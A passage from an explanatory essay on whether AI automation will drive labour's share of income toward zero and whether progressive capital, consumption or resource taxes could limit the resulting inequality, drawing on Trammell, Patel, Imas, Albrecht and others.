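Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services at most 1, so people could live very well with no human services at all. In a competitive market, prices are proportional to what one more unit adds to satisfaction, which is 10e^(−K) for the machine-made goods and e^(−L) for the services. Multiplying each price by its quantity gives spending, and labour's share of spending is

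L·e^(−L) / [L·e^(−L) + 10K·e^(−K)].

If L stays at 1, the labour share is about 9 percent when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and 99 percent when K is 10. As K grows, machine-made goods become so plentiful that their price falls faster than their quantity grows. People have more than enough of these goods and spend nearly all their income on other people's work.

Human services are also a luxury in this model. If the average person has five units of machine-made goods and one of human services, someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys no human services, while an extremely rich person spends about five sixths of their budget on them.

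The example shows a limitation of Albrecht's model. Like most growth models, it has a single good that people can either consume or invest, so building a new machine always means giving up the same amount of consumption. If robots can build robots but concerts need people, robots keep getting cheaper relative to concerts. Capital could then grow forever while its share of income fell to zero, so meeting Albrecht's condition is not enough to eliminate the labour share.

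Trammell and Patel's definition of full automation excludes this economy, because no machine-made good in it substitutes closely enough for human services. The disagreement is about whether their premise of full automation could come true.

### Why Trammell still expects the share to fall

Trammell lists several things besides labour that would be scarce: natural beaches, historical artefacts, flight paths for private jets, patented products and raw materials. Mining makes up 1.2 percent of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6 percent, so natural resources start with a larger share than performers. Armies, lawyers and advertisers also stay valuable however many there are, because each side benefits from having more than the other. These goods could keep labour from taking all income. Labour's share would fall to zero only if spending on at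 least one of them kept outgrowing spending on people. Trammell thinks this could happen with military equipment if the side that spends most is almost sure to win.

He also expects people to run short of time. A concert takes up an evening, and as the alternatives improve, the evening becomes more expensive to give up. He points out that many people already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber and wouldn't take the Uber even if it were free, just as few would go back to slow, bumpy horses. In a second formula, where human services take a fraction L of a person's time and N measures the quality of machine-made goods,

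u = (1 − L)·N(1 − e^(−K)) + L,

people stop using human services altogether once N(1 − e^(−K)) exceeds 1. This is one way that wages themselves could fall to zero. The switch is so abrupt because the formula gives the first minute with another person no more value than the last. The argument is more convincing for concerts than for a doctor who spends five minutes explaining a diagnosis that a machine made.

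Trammell's most important argument is that companies respond to saturation by inventing new goods. His example leaves this out by having only one kind of machine-made good, which people get tired of. Coca-Cola is in a stronger position than workers because it can restrict the supply of its original drink to the most profitable quantity. Yet the drink's share of American soda sales fell from over 50 percent in 1940 to under 20 percent today because competitors kept introducing new sodas.

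He makes the same point with the example of Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on singers. A thousand years later, people still spend almost nothing on singers, because they now have cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. If AI can invent new goods as well as make them, Trammell expects satisfaction to keep rising with capital for an extremely long time.

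He also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who studied American spending on 362 kinds of goods. Hubmer found that richer households spend more of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and that capital goods have been getting cheaper relative to consumption goods. Both trends should have raised labour's share of income, but it fell because technology created new uses for capital fast enough to outweigh them. Imas cites the same study as evidence that rich people tend to buy more human work. The two readings are compatible, since demand for human work can grow while labour's share falls, if technology lowers that share by more than the demand raises it.

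Imas and Trammell disagree more sharply about whether the spending of today's rich is a guide to future spending. Imas points out that billionaires spend a great deal on handmade clothes, art and carefully prepared food, though they could buy any machine-made product. Trammell replied in a comment under Imas's essay that the rich have probably bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages, yet people who are now hundreds of times richer still spend almost nothing on performers. He thinks billionaires' budgets are as poor a guide to future spending as a medieval English lord's budget would have been to the spending of an American on $40,000 today.

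This is a good reply for performers, but history is a poor test of the general claim, because people have also been needed to make almost everything else. Mongolians needed people to herd the horses, and phone companies need people to design phones. Trammell acknowledges that labour has escaped the fate of Coca-Cola mainly because nothing else could do what human minds and hands do. Nobody has yet observed how much people will pay for human work when its only advantage is that a human did it.

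His last reason is that some people can always use more capital, such as those who want to fill the universe with happy artificial minds, live for thousands of years or top the list of the world's richest people. If wealth ends up with the biggest savers, as Trammell and Patel expect, the economy's capital share approaches the capital share of their spending, which is close to 100 percent. In this version the labour share falls because wealth has already concentrated, so that fall can't also explain why wealth began to concentrate.

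### What Trammell and Imas agreed on in June

Trammell and Imas agreed on more in their interview with Patel than their essays suggest. Both expected that machines will eventually make at least some goods with no human work anywhere in the supply chain, though Trammell stressed that this could raise or lower the overall capital share. Both thought the direction depends on how quickly people find new uses for capital.

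Computing shows why this is hard to predict. The number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillion-fold, but the economist Chad Jones found that the share of the economy spent on computing has been falling. Trammell joked that Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power per chip, could equally mean that the value of computation halves every 18 months. AI may be reversing this decline. Patel noted that an Nvidia H100, a chip used to run AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out, because smarter models had made computing more useful.

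Trammell's central prediction was that people will keep spending a negligible share of their income on work they value for its human origin. Imas thought singers and ballerinas were the wrong examples of such work. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls pharmaceutical companies and talks to patients. If machines take over everything except the conversation, and patients pay more because a human is still there, the doctor has a relational job. Many existing jobs could survive this way, which makes Imas's category far larger than Trammell's. Trammell thought licensing rules and people's reluctance to let machines be judges or legislators would protect human jobs only temporarily.

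Imas wouldn't estimate any of this, because nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each part of a service. He wants economists to collect that data. Patel objected that no survey can measure demand for goods that don't exist yet, such as future drugs, and Imas agreed.

Imas conceded the most about people who accumulate wealth without end. He thinks human preferences don't usually work that way, but he accepted that the argument is right about anyone who does have such preferences. When Patel and Trammell argued that a handful of such people would be enough, he said he had no reply.

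### The American labour share so far

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the American labour share at 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was about 65 percent in the early 1950s, according to Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. The measure covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76 percent of GDP. By another measure, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the same quarter, while profits made up a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

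Small changes in these numbers mean little. After putting the second quarter at 52.8 percent, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figures going back to 2021, so the apparent rise since that quarter compares figures from before and after the revision. The revised data in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) show a fall of 1.6 percent from a year earlier, or about 0.9 percentage points. Revisions can be almost half that size. The bureau changed its first-quarter figure from an initial 54.1 percent to 53.7 percent. Its next revision is due on 8 December.

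Economists also dispute whether labour's share has had a long decline. In June, Imas mentioned research, probably by Andrew Atkeson (the transcript has "Atkinson"), that found no fall under constant accounting rules. American statisticians now count software and research as investment, which they once treated as running costs. That change raised measured profits and lowered labour's measured share without changing anyone's pay.

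If the decline is real, it began long before modern AI. Federal Reserve official Michael Barr dates it to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60 and 65 percent, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). GDN Online attributes it partly to weaker unions and globalisation. Workers' hourly compensation still rose 1.0 percent after inflation over the year to the third quarter, while labour's share fell.

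Even a clear fall in labour's share caused by AI would not show whether the share was heading to zero or would later recover, because the early data would look much the same in both cases. In Trammell's two-good example, the share falls from 29 percent when K is 0.1 to 9 percent when K is 1, then climbs towards 99 percent as K grows further.

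## Whether taxing capital would work

Trammell and Patel propose a highly progressive tax on capital for a fully automated economy, not the present one. They think automation would make redistribution easier, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work and new businesses. People also tend to see unequal income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less fair than unequal pay, so governments could perhaps equalize it without setting a precedent for wider intrusions on people's rights.

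Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidise small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every child. People care more about money they will spend themselves than about money their heirs will have, and around half of what they leave is money they didn't live long enough to spend. A tax on bequests should therefore reduce saving by less than a tax on the living would. Zvi replies that the very rich may not die in such a future, which would leave no inheritances to tax.

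Trammell and Patel also suggest a minimum spending rule for individuals, like the one American foundations face. Confiscating whatever people failed to spend would amount to a 100 percent tax on saving above some level. Zvi expects the rule to cause enormous waste, and Trammell and Patel admit that people might get around it by "spending" on things close to investment, such as research. Another suggestion is to help small investors earn what large ones earn, for example by letting banks invest deposits more freely or by taxing private and listed companies at different rates. That would narrow the gap in returns but not the difference in how much people save.

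A tax on land and other natural resources avoids the main problems with taxing capital, because it doesn't reduce the amount of land and nobody can move land abroad. But it can't raise more than the resources earn. If an acre brings in $100 a year, nobody will want to own it once the tax exceeds $100. Natural resources earn about 5 percent of world income, so even a tax that took all of it would leave the other 95 percent as unequal as before. Counting city land raises the limit somewhat. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to approach 100 percent eventually, and a resource tax could then be enough, but they think this may be a long way off.

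### The cost to growth

A capital tax makes people save less. At present, that lowers the level of income but not its long-run growth rate, which depends on better technology. In an economy that grows by accumulating capital, less saving means slower growth for as long as the tax lasts. Trammell and Patel concede this but still think the tax is worthwhile for anyone who wants to limit inequality. Tom Holden, an economist quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), concludes that capital taxes become less desirable as labour's share falls.

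In the simplest model of a capital-only economy, output is proportional to capital. If people value every doubling of their consumption equally, the economy grows at

g = (1 − τ)·r − ρ,

where r is the return on capital, τ is the tax rate on that return, and ρ is people's impatience. With a 20 percent return and 3 percent impatience, growth is 17 percent a year without a tax and 7 percent with a 50 percent tax. After 30 years of continuous compounding, the untaxed economy is 164 times its original size and the taxed one 8 times, a 20-fold difference.

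People would still be better off with the tax for a while. If the government shares out the revenue equally, they consume 13 percent of the capital stock each year instead of 3 percent, and consumption in the untaxed economy takes about 15 years to catch up. Lower tax rates do better over longer periods. This table shows the yearly payment to each person, in multiples of the average income when the tax began:

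| Tax on capital income | Growth | At the start | After 30 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.8% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 239 |
| 10% | 15% | 0.1 | 9 | 810 |
| 50% | 7% | 0.5 | 4 | 33 |

For someone with no capital, 50 percent is the best of these three rates for the first 20 years, and 10 percent is better for the next century or so. Zvi similarly says that a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. A moderate tax does more in the long run to support people who own nothing, so the case for a very high rate has to rest on the harm done by inequality itself.

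### Who would pay

Albrecht argues that until labour's share reaches zero, workers would bear the tax. If the tax pushes the after-tax return below what savers demand, they save less, and the capital stock shrinks until the pre-tax return rises enough to compensate them. Workers then have fewer machines to work with, so their wages fall. The more easily capital replaces labour, the more the capital stock shrinks. An agreement between all countries would stop capital from moving abroad, but it wouldn't stop people from spending their money instead of investing it.

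Zvi objects that the government could give the revenue to the workers. They would gain at first but could lose in the long run. In the earlier example, σ is 2 and workers keep a little over half of income. If the government took 50 percent of capital income after depreciation and gave it all to workers, their incomes would rise by 16 percent at first, before the capital stock changed. In the long run, capital per worker would fall by 65 percent and wages by 19 percent, leaving workers 8 percent worse off than without the tax, even counting the payments. In this model, no tax rate leaves workers better off in the long run.

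If savers insist on a fixed return, giving workers the tax revenue softens Albrecht's result but doesn't reverse it. His summary, "Capital escapes. Labor pays", is still misleading about inequality. Owners earn the same return on each machine, but they have far fewer machines, so their income also falls by 65 percent, while workers become only slightly poorer.

Under full automation, people who own no capital have little or no wage income to lose, so any payment is a gain. There would also be little besides capital income left to tax. Albrecht accepts that this makes capital the obvious target, though he credits the economist Basil Halperin with pointing out that governments could still tax consumption or a fixed resource such as land. His argument is a good reason not to introduce the tax during the transition, but Trammell and Patel don't propose that. Neither side offers a way to tell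 how low the labour share must fall before the tax starts to help people who live on wages.

### Taxing consumption instead

Holden proposes a consumption tax instead, because he thinks people should care about unequal consumption rather than unequal wealth. In their note of 3 January 2026, Trammell and Patel agreed that in a capital-only economy, a flat tax on consumption causes no inefficiency if the government pays out the revenue in equal amounts.

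Suppose a consumption tax takes half of all spending. Someone with $100 can buy $50 worth of goods now, or $60 worth after investing the money for a year at 20 percent. Waiting still lets them buy 20 percent more, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut the reward for waiting to 10 percent. The consumption tax would also let people who live entirely on the payments it funds consume half as much as the average person, no matter how concentrated wealth became.

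Trammell and Patel point out that if large investments earn higher returns, a few people will still end up with all the capital under a flat tax. Preventing this requires a tax bill that rises faster than wealth. A progressive consumption tax could do that, but it would also slow growth, because people whose fortunes keep growing would pay a higher rate on later spending. The rich might also put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rate.

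The claim that a capital tax is "essentially the only way" to prevent extreme inequality is too broad. Trammell and Patel narrow it in a footnote to inequality in wealth and pre-tax income, and acknowledge that a consumption tax could equalise what people have after tax.

A consumption tax also raises little while owners are reinvesting. In the untaxed economy above, people consume only 15 percent of income, so a tax that took half of all spending would raise 7.5 percent of income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to work well as the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour, but to become inadequate if autonomous AI systems absorb a growing share of resources themselves. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems directly. They compare this to harvesting, since taking more now leaves less to grow. The right rate depends on how much people discount the future.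 In a simple version, it equals their discount rate, perhaps 4 percent of the AI capital each year. If that capital returned 20 percent a year, the tax would take a fifth of the income from it.

The economist Tyler Cowen, writing on Marginal Revolution, would tax homes in good locations, luxuries such as paintings and yachts, and health care, which he expects people to buy much more of as they live longer. He is considering a nearer future, in which capital is still far from a perfect substitute for labour. In *A final remark on AGI and taxation* (2026), he adds that if AI greatly increases production, the United States won't need to raise taxes. That may be right about the government's budget, but it leaves open who gets the extra production. Zvi complains that Cowen's taxes would all fall on people and none on AIs, speeding up the transfer of wealth to AIs.

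### Paying out cash or shares

By June 2026, Trammell was treating the choice of tax and the use of the revenue as separate questions. In the interview with Patel, he suggested that governments could raise money through a broad tax, possibly on consumption, then buy shares in companies such as Anthropic and give them to everyone. He hoped populists wouldn't instead expropriate whichever company people had heard of. The main advantage of a consumption tax is that it doesn't discourage saving, and giving everyone shares would serve the essay's aim of spreading ownership. Patel worried that a capital tax would keep rising once it existed, as the American income tax had, and that this prospect would put off investors.

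In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank ways of using the revenue by how much control they give citizens. A basic income gives citizens cash, but they control companies only through the laws their representatives pass. A sovereign wealth fund, like Alaska's, owns shares on the public's behalf and pays out the dividends, so the state can also vote as a shareholder and still receives the income if a company moves abroad. Under "universal basic capital", citizens own the shares themselves.

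Imas preferred shares to a basic income because people who depend on a cheque depend on whoever is in power to keep paying it. Shares are safer in that respect, though a government may also be able to confiscate them. Shares also carry investment risk, since nobody knows which companies to put in people's portfolios. Trammell and Ho note that governments might restrict sales, since some people would otherwise sell their shares, spend the proceeds and have nothing left.

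### How quickly capital could leave

Taxing capital is hard even now because investors can invest elsewhere. Suppose investors have equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a 5 percent return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital after about eight years, which Trammell and Patel round up to a decade. At a 100 percent return, it takes seven months. Faster depreciation would speed this up because the machines left behind would soon be worthless. Robot factories could also be built anywhere, including places without skilled workers and perhaps international waters or outer space.

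Powerful countries can currently pressure tax havens. In 2010, the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 percent tax on payments from America if they didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. This worked partly because a country with few people has a small economy. Without that limit, a haven that started with 1 percent of the world's capital and attracted all new investment would have more than half of it after 14 years at a 5 percent return, or after one year at 100 percent. By then, it might be too strong for other countries to threaten.

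Zvi thinks the major powers could still tax capital on Earth if they wanted to, by controlling its movement and forcing weaker countries to comply. He sees no way to collect a tax from a distant galaxy. His view about Earth seems right if the powers act before a tax haven has grown large, but if returns are very high, they might have only months to do so.

Governments could also tax residents on everything they own, wherever it is. Moving a factory would then save nothing, and owners would have to leave to avoid the tax, as some do. According to ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026), the Google founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began cutting ties with California because of a possible wealth tax. But leaving a state is much easier than leaving a country, and Trammell and Patel themselves say people care much more about where they live than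 about where their capital is.

Trammell and Patel hope AI will help countries monitor one another and keep their promises, but they don't count on it. According to the note on their essay, Patel wrote when he shared it that he and Trammell saw no obvious solution to the problem.

### Whether voters would keep their power

A democratic government will tax the rich only if voters can make it. One theory is that democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could organise. If so, voters may lose their influence when nobody needs their work. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to destroy, and that AI may spread that ability widely, for example by helping people engineer biological weapons. They hope for a system that gives people enough of this power to demand a say in the law but not enough to wreck the world. They compare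 such a system to going to the gym once work no longer keeps people fit.

In his comment under the essay, Kulveit replies that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. If the threat did work, he adds, governments would have a reason to want fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. Governments also depend on people today to staff the army and police and to do the state's thinking, and he expects them to depend on people less as the labour share falls. Kulveit is more convincing here, because a government has reason to look after citizens whose work benefits it, but it gains nothing from their ability to cause a plague.

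Trammell and Ho give a better reason for hope: rich countries already support many people whose work has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. But most adults in those countries work or have worked, and nearly everyone expects to grow old, so this doesn't show that support would continue if hardly anyone's work had value. Trammell and Ho also consider giving citizens machines with "kill switches", which would let people shut down some production much as workers do in a strike. They recognise that this may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous. The switches would at least give people power over the machines themselves, but only if whoever controlled the army let people keep them.

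### Whether inequality would matter amid plenty

Ben Thompson of Stratechery asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material desires are met. He thinks the worry comes from people's tendency to judge their lives against other people's, which social media has made worse. Zvi would gladly accept freedom from ageing and death, and a thousand times his current wealth, even if other people owned galaxies. He also cites a recent metastudy in *Nature* which found that economic inequality does not equate to poor well-being or mental health, though it could only cover societies far more equal than the one the essay describes.

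By Zvi's account, Patel answered that it would be hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies, even if everyone else had $10 million a year. This objection is about fairness, and making everyone richer doesn't answer it, because the heirs' advantage would still come from investments made before they were born. It won't persuade someone who thinks only absolute living standards matter.

Both sides should worry that wealth turns into political power, since people can enjoy abundance only if those in power let them. Zvi accepts this argument and quotes the investor Paul Graham, who fears that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons and buy up news media. Trammell and Ho add that, in a world of self-replicating drones, the richest people could quickly turn their resources into political or economic control. The link between wealth and power is also the best reason to prefer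 a capital tax to a flat consumption tax, which would leave large fortunes intact.

Zvi linked the essay to a proposal for a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, which he considered disastrous. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked* (2026), and about 52 percent of voters rejected it in November 2026. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, and some of his party's usual allies also opposed the tax, so it is hard to say how much the spending affected the result.
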